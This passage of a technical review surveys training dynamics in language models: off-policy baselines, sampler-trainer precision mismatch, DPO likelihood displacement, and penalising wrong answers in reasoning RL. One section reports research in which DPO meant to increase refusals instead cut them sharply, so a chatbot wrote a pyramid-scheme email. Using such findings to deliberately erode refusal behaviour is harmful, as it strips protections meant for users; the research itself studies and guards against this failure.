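| After training, $V = 0.8$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer disappears in every case. A higher baseline only adds pressure against it, and this pressure also removes a correct answer that the sampler happened to produce less often. When the baseline is at or above the average reward, the model usually keeps a single response.

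A language model needs varied responses, so this loss of variety can severely harm it. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B on competition mathematics, using samples from a copy of the model that they updated every 250 steps. All seven runs with the usual baseline, the average reward, collapsed. Rewards were +1 or −1, and lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term that trains the model to imitate the older model's responses, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it the same way. On this account, such a small change helps because it supplies a positive phase that balances the suppression. This also explains the disagreement with Le Roux and colleagues, because bad examples need that balance when their push on the model never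 fades but can make up most of the training set when it does.

In an outside comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the lower baseline averaged 48.4 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4 per cent. GRPO is a common method that uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. But GRPO did better on all three sets of competition problems from the AMC and AIME, so the lower baseline's advantage is not general.

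The developers of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a large production model, also treated bad examples differently from good ones. During training, they discarded a response if it scored below average and its probability had fallen too far since it was sampled. They kept above-average responses however much the model had changed. They reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. They report that this improved stability in some training runs.

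In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) discard good and bad responses alike if their token probabilities have changed too much. They measure the change by averaging the absolute values of the log-ratios, because in a plain average a token that has become ten times more likely cancels one that has become ten times less likely. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 64.1 per cent with no filter, 67.3 per cent with a filter based on the plain average and 70.4 per cent with one based on absolute values.

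This lag is closer to that of persistent contrastive divergence than to the error of a short-run chain, although persistent chains keep moving as the energies change and an old batch does not. These language models also collapse visibly, whereas short-run training of image models can look stable while the energy is wrong.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even a new response may not be a sample from the model in training. Developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they therefore assign different probabilities to the same token. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the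 network, because a tiny difference can change which parts are selected.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so the model should eventually solve nearly all of them if the training method is sound. With BF16, the standard 16-bit number format, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73 per cent in one software framework and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. Switching both programs to FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds eight times more finely, raised accuracy to about 99 per cent.

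The switch changes the precision of the gradients as well as the samples, so it does not prove that the mismatch was the cause. They got stronger evidence by keeping training in BF16 and running only the sampling program in 32-bit precision. Training became fully stable, though sampling took nearly three times as long.

The sampler and trainer can disagree sharply on only a few tokens. In the training of *LongCat-Next* (2026), a model for text, images and sound, collapse often began with responses in which one or a few tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and about 0.01 in the trainer. The probabilities of the other tokens differed by only about 0.001. If such a response gets a negative reward, the update pushes down a token that is already unlikely in the trainer, which is when squeezing is strongest. The developers filtered these responses out.

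Researchers disagree about the root cause. Qi and colleagues blame rounding, but they also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) focuses on that growth and argues that the mismatch develops with the optimisation rather than being fixed background noise. Its remedy, halving the learning rate at regular intervals, kept the mismatch small and training stable. The two accounts are compatible if rounding creates the initial error and large updates amplify it. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) separates this error from the effect of old samples by comparing against a set-up in which the two programs agree exactly.

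This is the closest counterpart in language-model training to a short-run chain. Both draw samples with a procedure that uses the current weights but does not follow the distribution the gradient assumes, and the resulting error changes with each update. Users also receive text from the sampling program, much as short-run image generation kept the sampler and discarded the energy function. But the error has a different cause, because a language model's sampler does not need to mix.

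The error is also easier to correct. Both programs report the probability of every token, so developers can reweight each response by the ratio of the two probabilities. Qi and colleagues found that correcting each token separately only delayed the collapse, because it leaves the distribution of the preceding text uncorrected. Using the ratio for the whole response, and discarding responses whose ratio was too large, prevented the collapse but made learning slow, with a peak of 95 per cent. This correction can't be made for a Markov chain on images, because nobody can compute the probability that the chain arrives at a particular image after 100 steps.

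## Preference pairs that make the preferred answer less likely

Sampling from the current model does not determine where the lost probability goes. Researchers often find that DPO training makes both the preferred and rejected responses less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In some of their experiments, the probability moved to answers that meant the opposite of the preferred one.

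### Why both answers can fall

The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the DPO loss for a pair depends on the trained model only through the gap $\log p_\theta(y_w) - \log p_\theta(y_l)$. Suppose both log-probabilities start at −100. If the preferred response falls to −120, which makes it about 500 million times less likely, and the rejected one falls to −160, the gap grows by 40. The loss improves exactly as much as if the preferred response had risen to −80 and the rejected one had fallen to −120.

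Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log p_\theta(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The gap between the two log-probabilities changes by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$. This can happen only if the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the longer one. When the model is almost certain of a response, that response's gradient is short. A similar but less likely rejected answer can therefore easily lower the probability of a preferred answer when that probability is near 1.

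Unlearning a state in a Hopfield network has a similar side effect, since it also weakens stored patterns that overlap with that state. But all states in the network have the same vector length, so storing one pattern and unlearning another state by the same amount never weakens the stored pattern overall. Gradients in a language model differ in length, so training toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one with equal weight can still make the preferred answer less likely.

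### One prompt and answers of one token

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on small models, large datasets or long responses that share many tokens. Razin and colleagues removed all these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. Each prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement. In a talk, Razin (2025) gives the example "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals".

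Each run was 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, after a short period of ordinary fine-tuning. Each pair of answers had up to ten runs, each with a different prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during a run, averaged over runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in preferred token | Rising tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
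| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred answer's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. Where the last column shows "none", the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", which make no difference to a reader. Tokens with a different meaning became more likely when the two answers in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

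These falls are measured from a high point to a later low point within a run, not from the start of training to the end. In four of the six pairings, the preferred token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start. The shift to opposite answers was also temporary. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, Yes gained 40 percentage points on average in the first five steps, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 90 points. The experiment shows that DPO can promote the opposite answer for a while, which matters because ordinary training uses each pair only a few times and might stop at that stage.

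The preferred token's probability also fell when Razin and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning or used IPO, a related preference loss. With IPO, half of the drops were only 1 to 4 percentage points.

### How token vectors move the probability

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector $u_v$, and the token's logit is the dot product $u_v \cdot h$. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors.

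Razin and colleagues analysed training as if it could change each hidden vector freely. To widen the gap between the preferred token $w$ and the rejected token $l$, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $u_w - u_l$. This changes the logit of every other token $z$ in proportion to

$$u_z \cdot (u_w - u_l).$$

Tokens become more likely if their vectors point along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors, whatever they mean. If the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer.

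For example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative an answer is and one for how absolute it is. No is (1, 0), Never is (1.5, 1) and Yes is (−1, 0). Subtracting Never from No gives (−0.5, −1), which points away from negative answers because Never is more negative than No. If the hidden vector starts at (0.8, −2), one step of size 1 moves it to (0.3, −3). The table compares this step with one that raises the logit of No by 1 and lowers that of Never by 1.

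| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| After moving the hidden vector | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| After changing the two logits directly | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Moving the hidden vector makes No less likely and more than doubles the probability of Yes. It still succeeds by DPO's standard, because No goes from 5 to 17 times as likely as Never.

The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but real training changes them too. In the one-token case, this change always raises the preferred token's probability, so displacement occurs only if the movement of the hidden vector lowers that probability by more.

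In the real models, the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors was mostly at right angles to the preferred token's vector. For No (preferred) and Never in Gemma-2B, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along No's vector and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Moving the hidden vector along this difference therefore does little to make No more likely.

### A similarity score for longer answers

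For a response of many tokens, the model computes one hidden vector before each token. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ then includes a term for every pair of positions in the two responses. Each term is the product of two hidden vectors, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69 per cent of these coefficients were positive on average, and simplified the formula by setting them all to 1. Writing $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden vectors along the two responses, this gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

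$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the earlier condition for a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood, but it uses sums of hidden vectors instead of gradients. The score is high when $H_l$ extends far in the direction of $H_w$. Two identical responses score zero, and DPO has no effect on them because its two pushes cancel. Developers can compute the score before training by running the model once over the dataset.

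To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets by score. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a model on each group separately. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. With each higher-scoring group, the gain shrank and then became a growing loss. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their final hidden vectors predicted displacement.

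Length may explain part of this success. Nearly all inner products of hidden vectors are positive in these models, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues replaced the sums with averages to remove this bias when they later used the score to filter data.

The score does help explain why Chen and colleagues' DPO training collapsed when the rejected responses were copies of the preferred ones with two tokens swapped. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly concludes, from a separate analysis, that DPO can lower the preferred response's probability if the two responses are similar.

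Training on other prompts can further lower the preferred answer's probability. Hidden vectors for different prompts usually point in roughly similar directions, so training the model to give a certain answer to one prompt also moves probability towards that answer on other prompts. This can happen even if no two pairs in the dataset contradict each other.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

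Razin and colleagues then trained two chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests:

1. They took about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts.
2. The chatbot wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not.
3. If only one response was a refusal, that became the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.
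4. They trained the chatbot on these pairs with one pass of DPO.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The drops were similar on prompts held out from training.

The chatbots already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. When asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two refusals that differed by only a few words. After training on such pairs, it wrote the email. Lowering the probability of one refusal had also made similar refusals less likely, as expected from the overlap argument.

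Training on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, but so did training only on pairs in which neither response refused. Choosing the preferred one of two similar responses at random, rather than with the reward model, made little difference.

The setting was severe in that Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate they tried at which the loss still fell, 50 times the rate in their one-prompt experiments. They don't claim that such failures are universal, and they point out that many developers have used DPO successfully. But because the loss fell in these runs, a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the training had worked.

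### What normalisation alone predicts

Ren and Sutherland had suggested that displacement comes from the squeezing effect, which favours outputs that are already likely, regardless of what they mean. In the account of Razin and colleagues, how much a token gains depends on the directions of the token vectors, so an unlikely token can gain a lot if its vector points the right way. Under their account, but not under one based only on probabilities, replacing "Never" with an equally likely but unrelated word would change which tokens become more likely.

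The one-token experiments support the hidden-vector explanation over squeezing. Llama-3-8B at one point gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99, and squeezing should have kept it there. But "Yes" fell to 0.03, while less likely spellings of the same word gained probability. Razin and colleagues also proved that the preferred token cannot lose probability in this setting if the hidden vector stays fixed, because pushing the preferred token up offsets the squeezing caused by pushing the rejected token down.

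That proof covers a single token. Ren points out that the two pushes cancel less well in longer responses, and experiments on these show signs of squeezing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a 410-million-parameter model in which both responses lost probability, the most confident outputs gained it, and outputs that were already unlikely lost the most. The vector account is less informative about such cases, because Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how the probability of any long response changes but could not say in general which kinds of response gain. Both mechanisms probably operate in ordinary preference training.

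The refusal experiment shows that sampling both responses from the model's own distribution isn't enough to prevent displacement. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unusually improbable, which was not the case here because both responses in each pair came from the chatbot itself.

Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs of responses that other models had written and people had labelled. These pairs caused no displacement, probably because each contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. The learning rate was five times lower for this dataset, so the comparison is not quite fair.

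### When displacement does no harm

Some fall in the preferred responses is expected whenever a model changes. If $y$ is a sample from the reference model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) \leq 0.$$

So the average log-probability of the reference model's own responses must fall if training changes the model's distribution at all. This average covers everything the reference model might write, so a particular set of preferred responses can still become more likely, as the labelled refusals did. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier argument of this kind, which concluded too strongly that DPO inevitably makes the preferred response less likely.

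Most requests have many acceptable answers, so a preferred response can lose probability without harm if other good answers gain it. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign in this case and catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, so the lost probability is more likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups have found that DPO reduces performance on mathematics and reasoning, which fits this explanation.

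*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected responses also lost probability on test data. A fall in log-probability doesn't show whether the displacement is harmful, so one has to sample from the trained model and check what it writes.

### Filtering similar pairs

When Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs, refusal rates rose instead of falling. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses for this and the other datasets and losses they tried.

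| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with an added term for the preferred response | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on labelled pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering did not stop displacement. In Llama, the preferred responses still became about a trillion times less likely on average (a factor of $e^{27.7}$), but the chatbot refused more often, so most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. The added term prevented both the displacement and the drop in refusals, but it was less effective than filtering at increasing refusals, which was the purpose of the training.

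Filtering worked when it kept up to 15 per cent of the pairs, but keeping more brought back the drop in refusals. Filtering changes both the similarity of the pairs and the amount of training, so the improvement may not come entirely from selecting by score. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low scores, so selecting them directly might work nearly as well when developers have labels that identify these pairs.

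### Adding a positive phase

The added term is ordinary training on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

This is the positive phase that the gap alone does not guarantee. It plays the same part as storing the patterns again during unlearning in a Hopfield network. If $c$ is DPO's weighting factor for the pair, the preferred response now changes in proportion to

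$$(c + \lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2 - c\, g_w \cdot g_l.$$

In these experiments $\beta$ was 0.1, so $c$ started at 0.05. Razin and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for Llama, which tripled the initial upward push, and $\lambda = 1$ for Gemma, which made that push 21 times as strong. As the model learns to rank the pair correctly, $c$ shrinks but $\lambda$ does not, so the positive phase increasingly outweighs the negative phase.

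The term raises the probability of one particular text, the preferred response, so it also trains the model to imitate any faults in that response. It doesn't control which other answers become more or less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability of preferred responses hardly declined when its preference loss included such a term. This agrees with Razin and colleagues, but there was no run without the term to show how far the probability would otherwise have fallen.

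### Anchoring the preferred answer

Other losses act only when the preferred response's probability starts to fall. DPOP, an early example, gives that response extra weight whenever its probability is below its initial value. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) compared several losses on a toy problem. Under plain DPO, the probabilities of both responses went to zero. DPOP kept the preferred response's probability from falling but did not raise it. Adding the positive term worked better, as did BDPO, the paper's own method.

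Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let $t = p_\theta(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The usual KL penalty is the sum of $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, t \log t$ over all responses. They prove that DPO's loss is also correct for a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every solution to the second problem cuts the dataset's responses, including the preferred ones, to at most 37 per cent of their reference probability. This proves that the DPO loss allows preferred responses to become less likely, but not that training will make them so.

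Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In the loss, this divides $\beta$ by $t$ for each response, so $\beta$ doubles if a response's probability halves. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit post summaries and report less displacement with SquaredPO than with DPO.

SquaredPO also limits how likely a preferred response can become. Its implicit reward is $\beta (\log t)/t$, which peaks at $t = e$, so the loss lowers the response's probability once it is more than 2.7 times what the reference model assigns. This is a tight limit for a long response, whose probability can change by many orders of magnitude during training. Pipano and colleagues describe its overall performance only as competitive with DPO's.

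*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* softens the push against rejected responses, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* handles difficult pairs, those with a small margin, separately instead of applying the usual DPO update. It is unclear how much such changes improve the finished model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants by Li (2026), in which none did significantly better than the original after correcting for multiple comparisons.

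## Penalising wrong answers in reasoning training

In mathematics training, a program can check whether the answers that gain probability are correct, whereas nobody checks whether they are good in preference training. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known one. The policy gradient then uses a reward of +1 for a match and −1 for anything else. The negative samples come from the model in training and nearly all the labels are correct, although faulty reasoning occasionally reaches the right number. This makes it easier to see where the probability taken from wrong answers goes.

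### Training on mistakes alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split this training in two, updating the model only on its right answers in one run and only on its wrong answers in another. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 7,500 problems with eight solutions per problem. They then drew 256 solutions to each test problem and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions is right.

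If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $q$, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-q)^k$. Results for large k therefore depend mostly on problems that the model rarely solves. If $q$ falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, pass@1 drops by less than one percentage point, but pass@256 drops from 92 to 23 per cent. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
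|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Penalising wrong answers alone produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 without the loss at pass@256. Training only on right answers made the model worse at large k than it was before training. The MATH results are the most convincing, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.7 points is a difference of two problems. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time, and a model with more varied answers gets some of its score by luck.

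The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode for reasoning at length before answering, which Zhu and colleagues turned off during training. Training with penalties alone brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent it scores with the mode on. GRPO did equally well, while training on right answers alone brought no improvement. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

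### Why the two halves differ

In theory, training on right answers and training on wrong answers should have the same effect. The first gives rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second gives 0 and −1. These rewards differ by a constant, which acts as a baseline, so the average gradient is identical with unlimited fresh samples. In practice, the results differ because training uses few samples and takes many steps.

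Suppose a problem has two right answers, A and B, each with probability 0.40, and one wrong answer, W, with probability 0.20. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on the logits after a single sample.

| | A | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Right answers only, after sampling A | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Wrong answers only, after sampling W | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

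Suppose a model is equally likely to give two right answers, A and B, and sometimes gives a wrong answer, W. Training on right answers favours whichever one the model happens to sample. If it samples A, A becomes more likely to be sampled again, and repeated updates can eliminate B even though B is also right. Penalising W keeps A and B equally likely, and the updates stop when the model no longer samples W. Averaged over all possible samples, both methods change each logit by the same amount.

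Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and found that it fell quickly in training on right answers but stayed near its original level in training on wrong ones. *EAPO* (2026) describes the same contrast for a model trained on open-ended questions, so the pattern is not limited to mathematics.

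This depends on fresh samples. In the experiments of Arnal and colleagues with old ones, stronger penalties destroyed variety.

### One formula and two conclusions

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with the softmax derivative from the earlier four-token example. They conclude that probability moves to alternatives that were already likely under the model, which preserves its knowledge during the search for a better answer.

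Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, use the same derivative to prove a lemma and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. When the penalised token is not the most probable one, the most probable token's logit rises the most, so probability can concentrate on that token, as in the squeezing effect.

They also tracked the average log-probability of the first, second and third most likely tokens at each position during training. Under GRPO, the first approached 0, which means near certainty, and the second fell below −8, a probability of less than about 1 in 3,000. Training on right answers alone concentrated probability further, while training on wrong answers alone slowed the concentration but did not stop it.

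Yet Peng and colleagues also reproduced the result they seem to dispute. Across six mathematics benchmarks, their version of penalty-only training gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a pass@256 of 80.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 for the untrained model, 76.1 for GRPO and 72.5 for training on right answers alone. The two groups agree on the facts but measure different things. Probability at a typical position can become more concentrated while the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts rises, because most positions in a solution are routine and greater certainty there does the model little harm.

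An experiment by Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows when each effect dominates. They strengthened the penalty on selected tokens in wrong answers. As the one-step calculation predicts, entropy rose when these were the model's most likely tokens and fell when they were its least likely. Since on-policy penalties fall mostly on likely tokens, the result also helps explain why penalty-only training preserved entropy.

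The case for squeezing whole answers is weaker. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, lower the log-probability of one response $y^-$ by changing it by $\eta < 0$, and then renormalise. Every other response $y$ gets the probability

$$P'(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 + P(y^-)(e^{\eta} - 1)}.$$

Because $e^\eta - 1$ is negative, the denominator is below one and every other response becomes more likely by the same factor, whereas they conclude that nearly all become less likely. This is the even redistribution of the KL-regularised optimum. Squeezing happens because a gradient step also changes the other logits, an effect the proof leaves out.

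Their direct measurement is also inconclusive. They compared the log-probability of each model's greedy answers, which they expected squeezing to raise. On AIME 2024 it was −124.3 before training, −122.4 after GRPO and −124.3 after their own method. On AIME 2025 the values for three differently trained models are identical to seven decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

### Right answers that lose probability

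A right answer can lose probability because it resembles a wrong one. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes right answers that gain little probability or even lose it during GRPO, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement. The mechanism is the same one that Razin and colleagues found in preference pairs. For models that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives two conditions that make the effect worse: the wrong answer is already unlikely, and its hidden vectors are similar to those of the right one. Ren compared GRPO with a version that ignored the wrong answers, and concluded that including them can limit how much probability the right ones gain. He recommends filtering out only the harmful tokens in wrong answers, rather than the whole answers.

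Right answers can also lose probability because the model did not happen to sample them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, worked out how one training step changes the total probability $Q$ of all right answers, in a model with one logit per answer:

$$\Delta Q \propto (R_c - S)(1-Q)A + (S - R_w)\,Q\,B + S\,\big(Q\,U_w - (1-Q)\,U_r\big).$$

Here $R_c$ and $R_w$ are the rewards for right and wrong answers, and $S$ is the sum of each sampled answer's probability times its reward. $A$ and $B$ are the sums of squared probabilities over the sampled right and wrong answers, and $U_r$ and $U_w$ are the same sums over the unsampled right and wrong answers.

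The first two terms are never negative, so only the third can reduce $Q$. If the sampled rewards are positive overall ($S>0$), the step lowers the logits of all unsampled answers, including the right ones. If the rewards are negative overall, the step raises those logits. The loss of unsampled right answers is thus mainly a side effect of rewarding the sampled ones, which supports the case for penalties.

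Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show that $Q$ can grow while the unsampled right answers shrink. They also calculated how often an update misses a particular kind of right answer. GRPO learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all right or all wrong. If right answers have total probability $\mu$ and the rare kind has probability $\tau$, the chance that a group of $N$ solutions causes an update but contains none of the rare kind is

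$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

The table gives this chance for $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, beside their results for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Solutions per problem | Chance of an update that misses the rare kind | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 66% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

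The untrained model scored 10.9 and 70.5. Medium-sized groups do the most damage, because very small groups rarely cause an update and large ones rarely leave anything out. The values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ differ from problem to problem, so only the general shape should match. More direct evidence comes from a fixed set of correct solutions that had low probability under the original model. These lost the most probability with groups of eight, a common choice.

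The loss also extends across problems. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes where only one path counted as right. Pass@k could still fall, even though the model had no alternative solutions to lose. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), accuracy rose during training while pass@256 fell and the model became less confident in solutions it had previously got right. The paper attributes this to interference between problems.

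### What the model already favours

Penalty-only training gives right answers zero reward, so $S$ is negative whenever the model samples a wrong answer. The third term then helps if $U_r/Q$ exceeds $U_w/(1-Q)$, that is, if the probability of the unsampled right answers is concentrated in a few of them while that of the wrong ones is spread over many.

For example, suppose four answers have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the model samples the last one, which is wrong. One step of size 1 against it raises the first to 0.61 and lowers the second to 0.24. If the first answer is right, accuracy rises by 11 points. If the second is right, accuracy falls by one point, even though the sampled answer was correctly labelled as wrong. Over many samples this error corrects itself only if the model can also find a better answer, because the model then gives the wrong first answer more than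 half the time and is penalised for it.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the success of penalising wrong answers depends on the model's prior ability, measured by pass@k before training. Penalties alone worked when the model was already good at the task, as Qwen2.5-7B is at mathematics. On logic puzzles that the model found hard, training on right answers alone worked better than penalties alone. Ordinary training on both right and wrong answers worked in both cases.

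Peng and colleagues report the most striking failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on SynLogic logic puzzles using the weighting that had worked so well in mathematics, which gives right answers a tenth of full weight. They also tested the model on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Training on SynLogic | SynLogic, pass@1 / pass@128 | BBH, pass@1 / pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 / 28.7 | 42.4 / 94.2 |
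| GRPO | 34.0 / 48.6 | 54.4 / 86.8 |
| Right answers only | 27.3 / 43.6 | 54.9 / 82.8 |
| Right answers at a tenth of the weight | 0.8 / 3.9 | 15.4 / 38.8 |

When a group has one right answer among 16, this weighting gives 15 units of penalty for every 0.1 of reward. The model had few good puzzle solutions that could gain the probability taken from wrong answers. It had been much better at BBH, but training on problems it could not solve damaged that ability too. The effect of the penalty therefore depends on how good the model is at the training problems, and the harm can spread well beyond them.

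Tang and colleagues found a similar range of outcomes. Penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-7B-Math. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steadily improving, and the output eventually turned into garbled characters because each penalty moved some probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. A third model, which had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, got worse when trained with only penalties or only rewards. That model already reasoned well, so training with penalties alone can fail even when a model's most likely outputs are good.

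Even in favourable conditions, the benefit eventually fades. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of penalty-only steps, but not when they included right answers at a tenth of the weight. As in the Hopfield network, prolonged suppression does damage that something else must repair.

### Keeping good alternatives

The most direct way to miss fewer right answers is to sample more solutions per problem. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 training steps with 16 solutions per problem. Another 134 hours of training with 16 solutions raised its mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0. Training with 512 solutions instead raised it to 62.6 after 98 hours and 63.0 after 174 hours.

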